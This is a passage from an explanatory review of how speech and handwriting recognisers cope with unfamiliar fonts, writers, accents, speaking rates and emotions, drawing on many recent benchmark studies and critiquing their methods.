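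The WER also combines kinds of error that people and machines make in different proportions. In the Arabic experiment, the sighted listeners' responses had 19% omissions, 12% substitutions and 6% insertions, while Whisper's had 7%, 18% and 19%. The University of Zurich describes the same tendency in Patman and Chodroff's experiment: listeners who could not follow a sentence wrote down fragments, while Whisper filled the gaps with wrong information. The WER counts a missing word and a wrong one equally, although a gap is safer for someone reading the transcript because it is visible.

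Lu and colleagues propose grading errors by their consequences. The mildest errors change the wording but leave the situation intact, more serious ones change how a reader understands the utterance but not what it is meant to achieve, and the most serious change the outcome. The worst error largely determines a transcript's score, and the number of errors adjusts it slightly. The team had large language models grade about 12,000 pairs of correct and faulty transcripts, then trained a much smaller model to reproduce the scores. On audiobook recordings, the smaller model gave a small version of Whisper a better score than the large version of Meta's wav2vec 2.0 (0.10 against 0.13, where lower is better), although Whisper had the higher WER (4.0% against 2.9%).

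In a separate check, the new score ranked pairs of faulty transcripts the same way as human judges 84% of the time. The check was not fully independent, since the team used model predictions to settle disagreements between the two judges and to select the test sentences. Other proposals test whether a reader could still answer questions from the transcript, or whether it preserves the speaker's main intention. Lu and colleagues point out that one of the question-based measures needs four calls to a language model for every transcript, which is a lot for an experiment with thousands of recordings. To compare people with machines on any of these scales, researchers would also have to run the human transcripts, including their fragments and typing mistakes, through the same scorer.

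## How do recognisers of print and handwriting cope with new fonts and new writers?

How well recognisers cope depends mostly on how much else changes along with the style. Recognisers trained on only a few fonts fail on others, and handwriting recognisers can make so many errors on an unfamiliar archive that their output is nearly useless. But when the language, period and kind of document stay the same, an unfamiliar writer may add only one or two percentage points to the average character error rate (CER), although a few writers add far more.

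### Printed words in new fonts

To test recognisers on new fonts, Siddiqui and colleagues rendered 22,878 English words of two to seven letters as white-on-black images 100 pixels wide and 11 high, and set aside 30% of the words for testing. They used two kinds of recogniser, one with CTC and one with an attention decoder, and trained a separate copy of each from scratch on each type of image. The types included plain words in Courier, words in three or five fonts, words of selected lengths, words with three symbols such as "#" and "&" around them, words with black and white specks, and words with part of the top or bottom blacked out. The researchers then tested every copy on every type.

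Both recognisers were trained on Courier, Arial and Comic Sans, and both failed on new fonts such as Bookman Old Style and a bold italic Courier. The CTC recogniser was only marginally better than the other. The test images mixed familiar fonts with new ones, so accuracy on the new fonts alone was probably lower than the reported averages. Siddiqui and colleagues conclude that the recognisers rely heavily on the particular letter shapes in their training data.

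The finding that fonts hardly affect people's reading speed comes from earlier research, and nobody tested people on these images. The comparison is also uneven, because an adult reader has seen a great many fonts and these recognisers had seen one, three or five. The experiment shows that three fonts are too few, but it can't show whether a recogniser that had seen as many fonts as an adult reader would still fail.

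The two decoders differed more clearly on word length and added symbols. After training only on five-letter words, the attention recogniser did badly on other lengths, while the CTC recogniser coped much better. After training on three-letter and seven-letter words, both could read the lengths in between. When trained on words with symbols around them, the CTC recogniser could still read plain words, but the attention recogniser could not. The attention recogniser read "model" as "ode", apparently because it had learned to drop the characters at the edges instead of learning which characters are letters.

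Training on one kind of damage sometimes helped with another. Recognisers trained on specked words did about 18% better on partly covered words, perhaps because both kinds of damage require identifying letters from fragments. Both recognisers also tolerated about 1.5 times as much covering from the bottom as from the top. (The paper is inconsistent about the direction; this is the one given in its conclusion.) People also read well when the bottom half of a word is hidden, and they can cope with much more covering than either recogniser could.

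### Handwriting from another collection

Garrido-Munoz and Calvo-Zaragoza (2024), in *On the Generalization of Handwritten Text Recognition Models*, measured how well recognisers trained on one real collection of handwriting perform on another. They used seven collections in five languages and eight recogniser designs: four with CTC, one with an attention decoder and three hybrids. They trained each design on each collection separately and tested it on the other six, which makes 8 × 7 × 6 = 336 transfers. They gave the recognisers no examples from the new collection beforehand, not even untranscribed ones.

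The designs had an average CER of between 5.3% and 9.7% on the collections they had trained on, and between 37.4% and 53.9% on new collections. The figures for new collections are optimistic, because they include only the result from the best training collection for each test collection. One of the designs, the CRNN, has convolutional layers, which detect local patterns in the image, followed by LSTM layers and CTC. Its average CER on new collections is 38.5% when only those best results are included, but about 62% over all 42 of its transfers.

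Bigger networks did not help, across designs ranging from 1.7 million to 90 million parameters. The type of decoder made some difference. The CTC designs averaged 40.4% on new collections, while the designs that write one character at a time averaged 48.7%, perhaps because they have a stronger language prior.

Two of the CRNN's results illustrate how much the text matters. Both were measured on IAM, a standard set of modern English handwriting by 657 people. The CRNN had a CER of 35.4% after training on Rimes, a set of modern French handwriting by about 1,300 people, and 34.9% after training on the papers of the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, listed as the work of one writer from around 1800. Training on English made up for the older handwriting and the lack of variety among writers.

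### Is it the text or the appearance?

To find out which differences between collections matter most, Garrido-Munoz and Calvo-Zaragoza measured two of them. Textual divergence compares how often each short sequence of characters occurs. If P(j) is the frequency of sequence j in the training collection and Q(j) its frequency in the new one, then

textual divergence = average over n = 1 to 5 of Σ (over sequences j of n characters) P(j) × log(P(j) / Q(j))

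The sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when each sequence is as common in one collection as in the other. Suppose "th" makes up 3% of the letter pairs in an English collection and 0.3% in a French one. With natural logarithms, that pair adds 0.03 × ln 10, or about 0.07, to the sum for pairs.

For visual divergence they used an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers (512 here) and then rebuilds the image from them. They trained one autoencoder on each collection. The worse it rebuilds lines from another collection, the more the two differ in appearance:

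visual divergence = average squared difference between the pixels of the new images and their reconstructions

The researchers then ran a factor analysis, a statistical method that looks for a few hidden variables behind many correlated measurements. A factor made up mainly of textual divergence had a correlation of 0.62 with the error on new collections, while one made up mainly of visual divergence had a correlation of −0.3. They conclude that text matters most and appearance has a modest influence. *Zero-Shot Synthetic-to-Real Handwritten Text Recognition via Task Analogies* (2026) adopts this conclusion and looks for a remedy.

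An archive could use these measurements to estimate a recogniser's character error rate (CER) on a new collection without transcribing any of it. The study's predictions were off by 10.9 points on average, and about 70% were within 10 points.

The conclusion about appearance is doubtful, however. A correlation of −0.3 means that errors were slightly less frequent where visual divergence was higher, which is the opposite of the authors' interpretation. The visual measure probably misses the differences that matter for recognition. The pairs of collections it rates as similar have similar stroke density, and it may barely detect whether an "r" looks like a "v". If so, text will seem more important than it is. Textual divergence is also a proxy for other differences, since collections in different languages often come from different centuries and use different characters.

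Another experiment in the same paper separates language from appearance better, although the authors used it mainly to compare designs. They rendered 100,000 lines of text, in equal numbers for English, French, Spanish, German and Latin, using 4,000 fonts that imitate handwriting. They trained each design on one language at a time and tested it on the real collections. The fonts came from the same pool for every language, so differences between the languages come mainly from the text. These are the CRNN's error rates:

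| Test collection | Trained on the same collection | Trained on the best other collection | Trained on fonts, same language | Trained on fonts, best other language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAM (English, 1999) | 6.4% | 34.9% | 11.9% | 19.5% |
| Rimes (French, 2011) | 3.7% | 25.0% | 17.0% | 22.3% |
| George Washington (English, 1755) | 8.2% | 31.1% | 16.9% | 26.3% |
| Bentham (English, 18th–19th century) | 4.7% | 25.3% | 26.9% | 31.7% |
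| Saint Gall (Latin, 9th–12th century) | 7.2% | 33.6% | 21.4% | 25.8% |
| Rodrigo (Spanish, 1545) | 1.7% | 40.9% | 22.2% | 27.2% |
| ICFHR 2016 (German, 15th–19th century) | 5.2% | 78.7% | 77.6% | 78.1% |
| Average | 5.3% | 38.5% | 27.7% | 33.0% |

With the fonts held constant, training on the wrong language raises the CRNN's error rate by about 5 points on average. The increase is about 9 points for a hybrid with an attention decoder, which again fits a stronger language prior. Even with the right language, the CRNN's average error rate is 22 points higher than after training on the test collection itself. Part of that gap comes from style, such as letter shapes, ink and paper, and part from the text, because modern sentences are a poor guide to the spelling and abbreviations of a medieval or early modern manuscript. In the German collection, matching the language lowers the error rate by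 only half a point. Unfamiliar letterforms may be the main obstacle there, since training on German words hardly helps if the recogniser can't identify the letters.

The table is also relevant to the question that the experiment with five fonts left open. The CRNN trained on English fonts, with no real handwriting, had a CER on IAM about a third of that of the CRNN trained on the best real collection other than IAM. Variety in the training data probably explains part of this, though the rendered lines were also modern and numerous. TrOCR, which has had far more training than any of the eight designs, had a CER of 17% to 18% on the Washington and Bentham papers without training on them.

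A more recent result suggests that appearance matters more. Pathirage and colleagues tested their software, which redraws training lines, on seven collections in four languages. The CER was on average 13.5 points lower than with an earlier version of the method. Correcting the output with an LLM lowered it by only another 2.2 points. Part of the gain came from greater stability, because the earlier version's results varied widely from run to run. But the training lines contained the same words in both versions, so much of the improvement must have come from better imitation of the new collection's appearance.

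So a rise of 30 points on a new archive combines the effects of style, language, spelling and alphabet, and the results of these experiments differ on how much each contributes.

### The same lines with a different slant, pen or paper

Prijatelj, Grieggs and colleagues (2021), in *Handwriting Recognition with Novelty*, edited images of lines from IAM without changing the words. They describe a writer's style by four attributes that a program can measure: pen pressure, slant, character size and the space between words. Pen pressure is the average intensity of the ink pixels, and slant is whichever of eleven angles between −45 and 45 degrees best fits the writing. They treat the pen and the background separately.

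They also classify changes by their consequences. Managed novelty is a change that barely affects performance. Nuisance novelty is a change whose actual harm differs greatly from the harm the recogniser calculates internally. Their example is a stain that a recogniser keeps mistaking for a character, although the stain barely affects the page. Many of the style changes that interest researchers would count as nuisance novelty, because people can read the text as easily as before and only the recogniser has trouble.

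One recogniser, a CRNN, was trained on 50 IAM writers, some lines by six other people, some French letters and some lines with altered backgrounds. The system also had a component that flagged lines containing anything new. Across about 55,000 tests, each a stream of several hundred lines, the CRNN got 82% of characters right on familiar material and 62% on lines with a new writer, pen, background or letter style. A simpler recogniser trained only on the 50 writers fell from 85% to 47%. The extra training material may explain the CRNN's smaller drop, but the two systems also differed in other ways.

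The effects of single edits varied widely:

| Edit | Characters right | Change detected |
|---|---|---|
| Thinner strokes | 77% | 79% |
| Thicker strokes | 70% | 99% |
| Large slant to the right | 62% | 79% |
| Large slant to the left | 55% | 100% |
| Small slant | 52% | 86% |
| Larger writing | 33% | 99% |
| Blue ink | 78% | 98% |
| Red ink | 70% | 98% |
| Antique paper | 80% | 40% |
| Crinkled paper | 71% | 100% |
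| Blue fabric background | 40% | 98% |
| Random (Gaussian) noise | 14% | 100% |

Accuracy on antique paper and blue ink stayed near the 82% achieved on familiar lines, so these changes come close to managed novelty. Larger writing and a fabric background each lowered accuracy by more than 40 points. The individual figures are rough, since the small slant lowered accuracy more than the large ones did. How often the system detected a change was also a poor guide to how much that change hurt accuracy. It flagged blue ink nearly every time and antique paper less than half the time, although neither did much harm, and it flagged blue ink about as reliably as the fabric background, which halved its accuracy. A user who received a warning for every change would not know which transcripts to distrust.

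According to the paper, even children can read such documents effortlessly, but it includes no test of human readers. The claim is easy to believe for red ink or larger writing, but the noise that cut the recogniser's score to 14% might also have troubled people.

### New writers in a familiar collection

Real writers differ in all these attributes at once, though seldom as drastically as the edited lines. *BullingerDB* measured the effect in letters to and from Heinrich Bullinger, a 16th-century Swiss church reformer. It trained recognisers on letters by 144 people, each with at least 50 letters in the collection, and tested them on other letters by the same people and on letters by 652 others. All of them wrote within about five decades, mostly in Latin or an early form of German, so the main difference between writers is their handwriting, although their choice of words also varies.

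The unfamiliar writers raised error rates surprisingly little. TrOCR's character error rate (CER) rose from 8.2% to 9.6%. A CTC recogniser about one-seventieth its size went from 8.3% to 9.7%, and the smallest recogniser in the test, with fewer than a million parameters, went from 17.9% to 19.4%. These increases are about 1.5 percentage points, whereas moving to a different collection adds 30 points or more.

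TrOCR did far worse than average on three of the unfamiliar writers, with a CER of at least 50% for each. It ended one line with "adit" where the reference transcript has "reipublicae Christi". Error rates varied much less among the familiar writers. A scholar with letters by many correspondents would therefore get usable transcripts for most of them and near-gibberish for a few, and could not tell this from the overall error rate.

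A recogniser produced the reference transcripts, and its CER was 6.5% on 50 pages that people also transcribed by hand. If this recogniser and the tested ones misread an unusual hand in the same way, the mistake counts as correct, so the true effect of a new writer may be larger than 1.5 points. The study also has no human baseline, and according to the paper, the letters are difficult even for experts.

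### Pens that record movement

Pen-based recognisers process the movement of the pen instead of an image of the writing. Garrido-Munoz and colleagues point out that this movement reveals the order and direction of the strokes, which an image does not contain. Writers can differ in both, so the extra information does not necessarily make a recogniser less dependent on style.

*Robust and Efficient Writer-Independent IMU-Based Handwriting Recognition* (Li, Hamann and colleagues, 2025) describes a recogniser for a pen that contains motion sensors. The pen records acceleration, rotation, orientation and the force on its tip but, unlike a tablet, does not record the tip's position on the page. The recogniser combines convolutional and LSTM layers with CTC. In a test on English and German words, it had a character error rate of 9.4% for people whose writing was absent from the training data. Many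 of its errors were confusions between capital and small letters of the same shape, such as "C" and "c".

The team also trained and tested the recogniser on adults and on children aged 12 or under, always with different people in training and testing:

| | Tested on adults | Tested on children |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on adults | 11.0% | 35.9% |
| Trained on children | 36.2% | 15.0% |

Children's writing is somewhat harder to recognise, but a recogniser's unfamiliarity with a group's writing matters far more. A recogniser trained on children's writing did as badly on fluent adult writing as one trained on adults' writing did on children's. The adult-trained recogniser had nearly twice as many training samples as the child-trained one, so lack of data can't explain why it did badly on children's writing. The two groups' samples differ somewhat in which letters they contain, which may account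 for a small part of the gap.

Children under 14 write much more slowly than older people, and with more interruptions. These differences directly alter the sensor signal but are largely invisible in the finished word, so human readers don't have to allow for them. They account for part of this recogniser's sensitivity to style, and a recogniser that worked from images of the same words might show a smaller gap.

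### Vision-language models

Vision-language models, which are LLMs that also accept images, have been trained on a far greater variety of writing than any specialised recogniser, but that alone did not make them good at handwriting. Garrido-Munoz and Calvo-Zaragoza tested three such models without further training (LLaVA 1.6, Kosmos-2 and InstructBLIP), and the CER was between 75% and 95% on every collection.

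Newer models do better. *Benchmarking Vision-Language Models for Urdu Nastaliq Handwriting Recognition* (2026) compares six systems on handwritten Urdu. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest character error rate (CER), followed by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. Both did better than UTRNet-Large, a specialised recogniser that was at a disadvantage because it had trained on printed Urdu. Claude Sonnet 5 beat UTRNet-Large by 4.3 points (95% confidence interval 3.3 to 5.1). But its CER was about 27%, counting the five images it refused to transcribe as complete failures. The test images may also have been in the commercial models' training data, in which case the result is weak evidence of how well those models read new writers.

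A test on Manchu shows more clearly how much accuracy a specialised recogniser can lose on a new style. In *Finetuning Vision-Language Models as OCR Systems for Low-Resource Languages* (2025), a CRNN got 99.8% of words right on computer-generated images like those in its training data, but 72.5% on 218 samples of real handwriting. Its character error rate rose from 0.01% to 9.3%. A vision-language model fine-tuned on Manchu generalised better to the handwriting. With 218 samples, the CRNN's 72.5% has a margin of error of about six points, but the 27-point fall is far too large to be chance.

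A model's ranking depends on more than its size and general ability. *OmniHandwritingOCR* (2026) reports that results depend strongly on the language. Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a large vision-language model from China, had a character error rate of 10.4% on Chinese handwriting, and the Qwen models as a group did consistently well on it. Some text recognition models with one to three billion parameters remained competitive overall. The paper attributes this to training data and to how a model handles image resolution, among other things.

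Additional training on handwriting can turn even a small vision-language model into a very accurate recogniser. In *ExpertHTR*, Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 0.8 billion parameters on seven collections in six languages. Its character error rate on IAM was 2.96%, compared with 4.16% for the best published specialised system. The test pages came from the same seven collections, so the result does not show how the model would do on an unfamiliar archive.

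Dang and colleagues also found that small vision-language models, after ordinary training on handwriting, often produced words that fit the context but not the strokes, as attention decoders do. The team suspected that the models' visual input was too coarse, since each unit covers about 32 by 32 pixels and a dot or an accent may fill only a few pixels. When they gave their model access to finer detail, its average character error rate fell from 8.81% to 6.81%. But when they removed that detail and supplied the correct preceding text, the model's probabilities for ordinary characters did not change. The improvement came mostly from fewer skipped and repeated lines and better handling of crossed-out and illegible words.

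## How do speech recognisers cope with accents and ways of speaking?

In a recent test, even the best open recogniser made more than twice as many errors on the hardest accent as on the easiest. Fast, emotional or conversational speech can raise the error rate as much as an unfamiliar accent. But speakers who differ in accent usually differ in other ways too, so it is much less certain how many of these errors the accent itself causes.

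### Fourteen accents in one test

For *AppTek Call-Center Dialogues* (Beck, Beranek and colleagues, 2026), 156 people with 14 different accents of English acted out calls between customers and agents. They picked a topic, such as banking or travel, and talked without a script for 5 to 15 minutes. Transcribers who were native speakers or knew the accent wrote out all 129 hours without a recogniser's draft, which might have biased them. The recordings were new, so none of the 12 open recognisers tested could have trained on them. The table gives the word error rate (WER) for seven of the 12.

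| Recogniser | Average | Easiest accent | Hardest accent | Gap (points) | Hardest ÷ easiest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-ASR 1.7B | 8.3% | 4.7% (Australian) | 11.1% (Scottish) | 6.4 | 2.4 |
| Parakeet v3 | 9.2% | 5.2% (Australian) | 12.9% (Chinese) | 7.7 | 2.5 |
| Canary 1B v2 | 11.2% | 6.6% (Australian) | 14.9% (Singaporean) | 8.3 | 2.3 |
| Kyutai STT | 11.3% | 5.9% (Australian) | 16.5% (Singaporean) | 10.6 | 2.8 |
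| Granite 8B | 11.9% | 6.2% (Australian) | 18.8% (Singaporean) | 12.6 | 3.0 |
| Whisper large v3 | 15.0% | 8.1% (Australian) | 20.1% (Chinese) | 12.0 | 2.5 |
| Whisper large v2 | 16.0% | 9.3% (Australian) | 33.0% (Indian) | 23.7 | 3.5 |

Across the 12 recognisers in Beck and colleagues' results, the more accurate ones tend to have smaller gaps between accents, both in points and as a ratio. Among the five most accurate, though, the ratio stays between 2.2 and 2.5, so people with the hardest accents would get fewer errors from a better recogniser, but still more than twice as many as an Australian. Beck and colleagues conclude that better average accuracy does not automatically make a recogniser robust to accents. They cite Parakeet, which is an exception to the trend because it has a better average than Canary but a larger relative gap. They print the two gaps as 48% and 26%, but their results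 give 148% and 126%.

Accent can't explain all of these differences. The Canadian speakers had an average WER of 9.9% and the general American speakers 7.1%, although the two accents are very similar. With only 10 to 16 speakers per accent, a few people who mumble or have poor microphones can move a group's average by that much, so a difference of two or three points between any two accents is weak evidence about the accents. The difference between Australian speakers (6.2%) and Singaporean speakers (14.8%) is much stronger evidence, especially because every recogniser did better on the Australians.

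The way software cuts up a long recording can matter more than the speaker's accent. Whisper large v3 had an average WER of 10.7% when people marked the start and end of each piece, 15.0% with the automatic cutting used for the table, and 42.9% when the recordings were cut every 30 seconds. Some of its apparent difficulty with accents may come from badly placed cuts.

### The same accents in other recordings

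Tu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *GigaSpeechBench*, collected ten hours of unscripted speech from YouTube for each of six English accents. Four of the accents and several of the recognisers are also in the call-centre test, so the results can be compared directly:

| Accent | Qwen3-ASR 1.7B, call centre | Qwen3-ASR 1.7B, YouTube | Whisper large v3, call centre | Whisper large v3, YouTube |
|---|---|---|---|---|
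| Indian | 10.3% | 7.0% | 11.9% | 7.9% |
| Singaporean | 10.9% | 12.4% | 18.0% | 14.0% |
| Chinese | 10.3% | 14.6% | 20.1% | 17.3% |
| Scottish | 11.1% | 24.3% | 17.3% | 27.2% |

Qwen's error rate was only slightly higher for Scottish speakers than for Indian speakers in the call-centre recordings, but more than three times as high on YouTube. The recogniser was the same, so the difference must come from the recordings. The Scottish speakers on YouTube may have had broader accents, talked over one another more or discussed less familiar subjects. A published error rate for "Scottish English" therefore describes a particular set of recordings and is a poor guide to how accurately a recogniser will transcribe another Scottish speaker.

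A few systems did badly on only one accent. Microsoft's Azure had a WER of 33.0% on Indian English, the easiest accent for most of the other systems. FunASR-MLT-Nano, a small multilingual recogniser, had a WER of 72.1% on Japanese-accented English but 14.0% on Filipino English. A multilingual recogniser can mistake a strong accent for another language and start writing in that language. This would produce error rates this high, but the totals alone aren't enough to tell whether it happened.

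Grouping speakers by whether English is their first language gives a more regular pattern. In *RW-Voice-EQ Bench*, Ayllon, Baird and colleagues (2026) tested 40 recognisers for the voice company Hume AI, using online videos with 23 accents. Among the systems compared, WER was between 2.2 points (ElevenLabs Scribe) and 8.0 points (AssemblyAI Universal-3 Pro) higher for non-native speakers than for native speakers. Many of the recognisers had their highest WERs on people from countries such as India, Nigeria and the Philippines, where English is widely used as a second language, rather than on foreign learners. On this group, the ten best systems had WERs of 6.6% to 13.0%, compared with 4.4% to 7.0% on native speakers. Each accent had only ten clips, so the results for these broad groups are more reliable than those for single accents.

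Ayllon and colleagues suggest that the training data contain too much native speech. That is plausible, but the speakers in the videos also chose their own words, and a language prior learned mainly from American text would assign lower probabilities to Indian or Nigerian turns of phrase.

### Shifted vowels, merged vowels and dialects

An accent can affect a recogniser in two ways that the word error rate does not distinguish. In much of the American South, people pronounce the vowel of "ride" as one long sound, so other Americans may hear "rod". But Southerners pronounce "rod" differently, so anyone who knows the accent can tell the two words apart. A recogniser trained on enough Southern speech could learn to distinguish them by sound too.

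Many of the same speakers pronounce "pin" and "pen" alike. Training on their speech can't teach a recogniser to tell the two words apart by sound. It has to rely on context, as the speakers' neighbours do, so a good language prior matters more here than recognising sounds accurately. In the call-centre test, Southern speakers had an average WER of 8.8%, against 7.1% for general American speakers. Researchers would have to list the words that recognisers confused to find out how much of this difference comes from shifted vowels and how much from merged ones.

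Dialects differ in words and grammar as well as accent. Tu and colleagues tested several systems on six groups of Chinese dialects, and the lowest character error rate (CER) for each group ranged from 6.1% for Yue, which includes Cantonese, to 43.2% for Gan. Whisper large v3 had a CER of at least 39% on all six. Dialects like these are an extreme change of style. A Mandarin speaker who has never learned Cantonese can't follow it either, so a recogniser's failure on an unfamiliar Chinese dialect isn't evidence that it processes speech differently from people.

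### British accents and bad sound

In *Mind the Accent Gap* (Haq, Rudovic and colleagues, 2026), a study from the British bank NatWest, 90 people read aloud from a pool of 200 questions that customers might ask about their spending. Using prepared questions removes most of the differences in wording. Haq and colleagues grouped the speakers as Scottish, Southern English, other British and non-British. They then altered the clean recordings by adding echo, background noise, other voices, the effect of a telephone line, or a combination of device and distance effects, so every accent was tested in every condition.

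Acoustic conditions affected WER far more than accent did. The average WER was 6.0% on the clean recordings, 11.8% with noise, 20.0% with other voices and 28.6% with the combined effects. In ten of the 11 set-ups, average WER across all the conditions differed by only 1.5 to 3.3 percentage points between the four groups of speakers. The size of the acoustic effect depends on how harsh the researchers made the conditions, and British accents cover a narrower range than the 14 in the call-centre test. Even so, a difference in sound quality between two groups' recordings could easily look like a large accent effect.

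With Whisper Turbo, southern English speakers had the highest WER of the four groups (18.2%) and non-British speakers had the lowest (14.9%), contrary to the usual expectation that recognisers favour the standard accent. The non-British speakers may have done well because they read a prepared question, which gave them no chance to use unfamiliar phrasing. They would probably have been harder to recognise in free conversation.

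The one large gap between the accents appeared when a recogniser received the sound in short chunks. With whole recordings, Qwen3-ASR 1.7B had a WER of 11.4% on Scottish speakers and 11.8% on Southern English ones. When the team fed it the same recordings in one-second chunks, to imitate live use, its WER rose to 12.9% on the Southern English speakers and 22.2% on the Scottish ones. The network and its training were the same, but less of the following speech was available as context, and ambiguous vowels may depend more on that context. Haq and colleagues also found that many of the errors with chunked input were extra filler words, so a few recordings with long runs of invented text may account for part of the increase.

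### Faster speech

To test speaking rate, Jin, Srirag and Joshi sped up recordings of people discussing research papers. They describe the recordings in *PAREDA* (2026), which has one Australian, one Indian and one northern Chinese speaker. The table shows the WER at normal speed and at 1.5 times normal speed:

| Recogniser | Australian speaker | Indian speaker | Chinese speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
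| Whisper (OpenAI's online service) | 18.2% → 26.0% | 9.6% → 14.8% | 15.0% → 20.8% |
| Phi-4 | 8.6% → 20.8% | 9.0% → 16.2% | 8.6% → 23.0% |
| CrisperWhisper | 5.1% → 25.6% | 4.1% → 17.1% | 4.4% → 22.2% |

At this speed, a vowel that used to fill six frames fills four, so the recogniser has less evidence for each sound. It also has to apply patterns it learned at other speeds. All three recognisers got worse on all three speakers, and CrisperWhisper lost most of its lead.

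Part of that lead came from how the transcripts were made. CrisperWhisper wrote the first draft of every transcript and the team corrected it by hand, so any mistake they overlooked would count in CrisperWhisper's favour at normal speed. On faster recordings, the recogniser would no longer make exactly the same mistakes, so some of the steep rise in its errors may reflect the loss of this advantage.

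Jin and colleagues conclude that speaking rate limits accuracy more than accent does, but three speakers are too few to support this. Their figures suggest instead that speeding up the recordings exposed a difference between the speakers that was hidden at normal speed. Phi-4's WER varied across the three speakers by only 0.4 points at normal speed, but by 6.8 points at the higher speed. As in the earlier example of "pan" and "pen", the correct word may have scored highest for all three speakers at normal speed, but by a narrower margin for some of them. The Australian and Chinese speakers may also have talked faster to begin with.

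A sped-up recording only roughly imitates a fast talker. People who hurry shorten vowels more than consonants and run words together, so "did you" becomes "didja", whereas software shortens every sound by the same proportion. The simplest method also raises the pitch, by half at this speed, unless the software corrects for it. The number of errors for naturally fast speakers might therefore be higher or lower than these figures.

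### Joy, anger and sadness

Strong emotion changes pitch, loudness, speed and the shape of individual sounds, and how this affects recognisers depends on the emotion. Ayllon and colleagues tested this with 620 short clips from online videos. They grouped the clips into excited positive speech (such as amusement and joy), excited negative speech (such as anger and fear) and subdued negative speech (such as sadness and boredom).

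The ten best recognisers all had higher word error rates on excited positive speech (joy and laughter) than on excited negative speech (anger and fear), by 3.3 to 5.1 points. ElevenLabs Scribe's rates were 7.8% and 4.2%, and Qwen3-ASR 1.7B's were 9.3% and 4.4%. Ayllon and colleagues think this is because training collections contain too little joyful speech and people pronounce words less regularly when they laugh.

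The results for subdued speech suggest that the clarity of the speech may matter more than how common the emotion is in the training data. None of the ten best systems had a WER below 7.7% on sad or bored speech, and for Scribe and Qwen it was nearly as hard as joyful speech. Angry and fearful speech were unusually easy. Angry people often speak loudly and stress each word, while sad people tend to mumble and laughing people interrupt their own words. However, the clips came from different people saying different things, so the angry speakers may have used simpler words.

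### Reading aloud and conversation

Most older tests use recordings of people reading aloud, which are easier to recognise than conversation. Tu and colleagues compared results on FLEURS, a collection of read sentences, with results on their own YouTube recordings in the same languages. Whisper's WER rose from 6.2% to 27.4% for Indonesian and from 7.9% to 18.2% for Vietnamese. The lowest WER of any system rose from 2.9% to 14.9% for Indonesian and from 2.7% to 9.6% for Vietnamese.

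The manner of speaking only partly explains these increases. People in conversation hesitate, start again and pronounce unstressed words indistinctly, but the YouTube recordings also have background noise, overlapping speakers and more varied subjects. To test manner alone fairly, researchers would record the same people holding a conversation and later reading out its transcript, with the same microphone in the same room.

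Conversation also changes which recogniser is best. In the Hume AI test, ElevenLabs Scribe had the lowest WER on accents, emotions and background sound, but on conversations between two people it came third, with 7.3%. Qwen3-ASR 1.7B came first, with 6.5%. Ayllon and colleagues point out that Qwen and several other systems that did well on conversation have a built-in language model. A language model that strongly favours likely wording can fill in an unstressed "to" or "of" that the speaker barely pronounced, but it can also replace an unusual phrase with a common one.

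Some recognisers also have an unfair advantage on the older tests. Ayllon and colleagues examined 11 systems for signs that they had memorised public test recordings. They silenced names and numbers in the audio and checked whether the recognisers still transcribed them. They also checked whether the recognisers repeated errors in the official transcripts. Most of the systems, including several of the most accurate, showed signs of memorisation on at least one test.

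The memory seems to be tied to the sound of the recording. When a synthetic voice spoke the correct version of a sentence, recognisers that had repeated the mistake in the official transcript mostly transcribed it properly. This is a problem for anyone who studies style by re-recording a public test set in new voices. The error rate could rise because the recogniser can no longer rely on its memory of the original recording, even if the new voice is no harder to transcribe.

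### How accent and manner mix inside a recogniser

Accent and manner of speaking are hard to separate in test results, and they also seem to be mixed in the numbers a recogniser computes from the sound. Perez-Toro, Arias-Vergara and colleagues (2026), in *Do Speech Representations Preserve Regional Accent Across Read and Spontaneous Speech?*, studied this with recordings of 500 German speakers from nine regions, almost all of whom both read prepared material and spoke freely.

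The team passed the recordings through Whisper's encoder and averaged its output over time, so that each speaker's reading became one list of numbers and their free speech another. They then trained a small network to predict the speaker's region from the list, using 70% of the speakers, and tested it on the other 30%. They scored it by averaging the proportion of correct answers over the regions, so that each region counted equally:

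score = (1/9) × Σ (over regions) (speakers correctly assigned to the region) / (speakers from the region)

Guessing would score 1/9, or 0.11. The small network scored 0.49 when trained and tested on reading, and 0.43 when trained and tested on free speech, so Whisper's numbers contain information about regional accent in both manners of speaking. But when the network was trained on reading and tested on free speech, it scored 0.11, no better than guessing. When it was trained on free speech and tested on reading, it scored 0.18.

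The team had similar results when the network predicted the location of each speaker's home town. Its typical error was 148 km within the same manner of speaking. Across the two, it was 363 km, which is worse than the 242 km error from always guessing the average location.

Information about a speaker's region can be present and still be useless, as an invented example with one number instead of a long list shows. Suppose Bavarians average 3 when they read and speakers from the north average 1. A network trained on reading learns to label anyone above 2 a Bavarian. If free speech adds 4 to everybody's number, the averages become 7 and 5. The difference between the regions is unchanged, but the network now labels everyone a Bavarian. With nine regions, giving everyone the same label scores 0.11, because the network is right about only one region.

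If the real shift were this simple, subtracting the average for each manner of speaking would restore the accuracy. If accent affects different numbers in reading and in free speech, the subtraction would not correct for it. The team did not try this subtraction, but they ruled out some simpler explanations. Differences in recording length had almost no effect, and age and sex alone predicted the region hardly better than chance. Repeated sentences explained a little, since the score within reading fell from about 0.48 to 0.40 when the test sentences were new.

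The speakers' accents may also have changed between the two tasks. They read mostly numbers, commands and set sentences, which encourage a standard pronunciation. For the free speech, they imagined they were talking to someone from their home region, which encourages dialect. A Bavarian may have had a much stronger accent in the free speech, so part of the drop could come from the speakers rather than from Whisper.

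Other kinds of network separated accent from manner of speaking more clearly. One that other researchers had trained to tell speakers apart by voice scored only 0.25 within the same manner of speaking and 0.23 across the two manners, so it contained less information about region, but most of that information carried over. Across the ten sets of numbers that the team compared, accent carried over better in those where a speaker's reading and free speech were closer together (a rank correlation of 0.74). This result is only suggestive, because there were just ten cases and several were closely related.

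This does not show that Whisper transcribes free speech badly, because the small network predicted regions rather than words, and the averaging had removed the order of the sounds, which a recogniser needs to transcribe a sentence. A recogniser could even improve by discarding information about accent, as long as it still identified the words. The result matters because a correction for accent learned from people reading aloud may not work on the same people in conversation. Most collections of accented speech are recordings of people reading aloud, so this is worth testing directly on transcripts.

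### Mishearing and biased judgement

Software that acts on or rates what people say can harm speakers because of their accent in two ways. It may get their words wrong, or it may get the words right and still treat the speakers differently.

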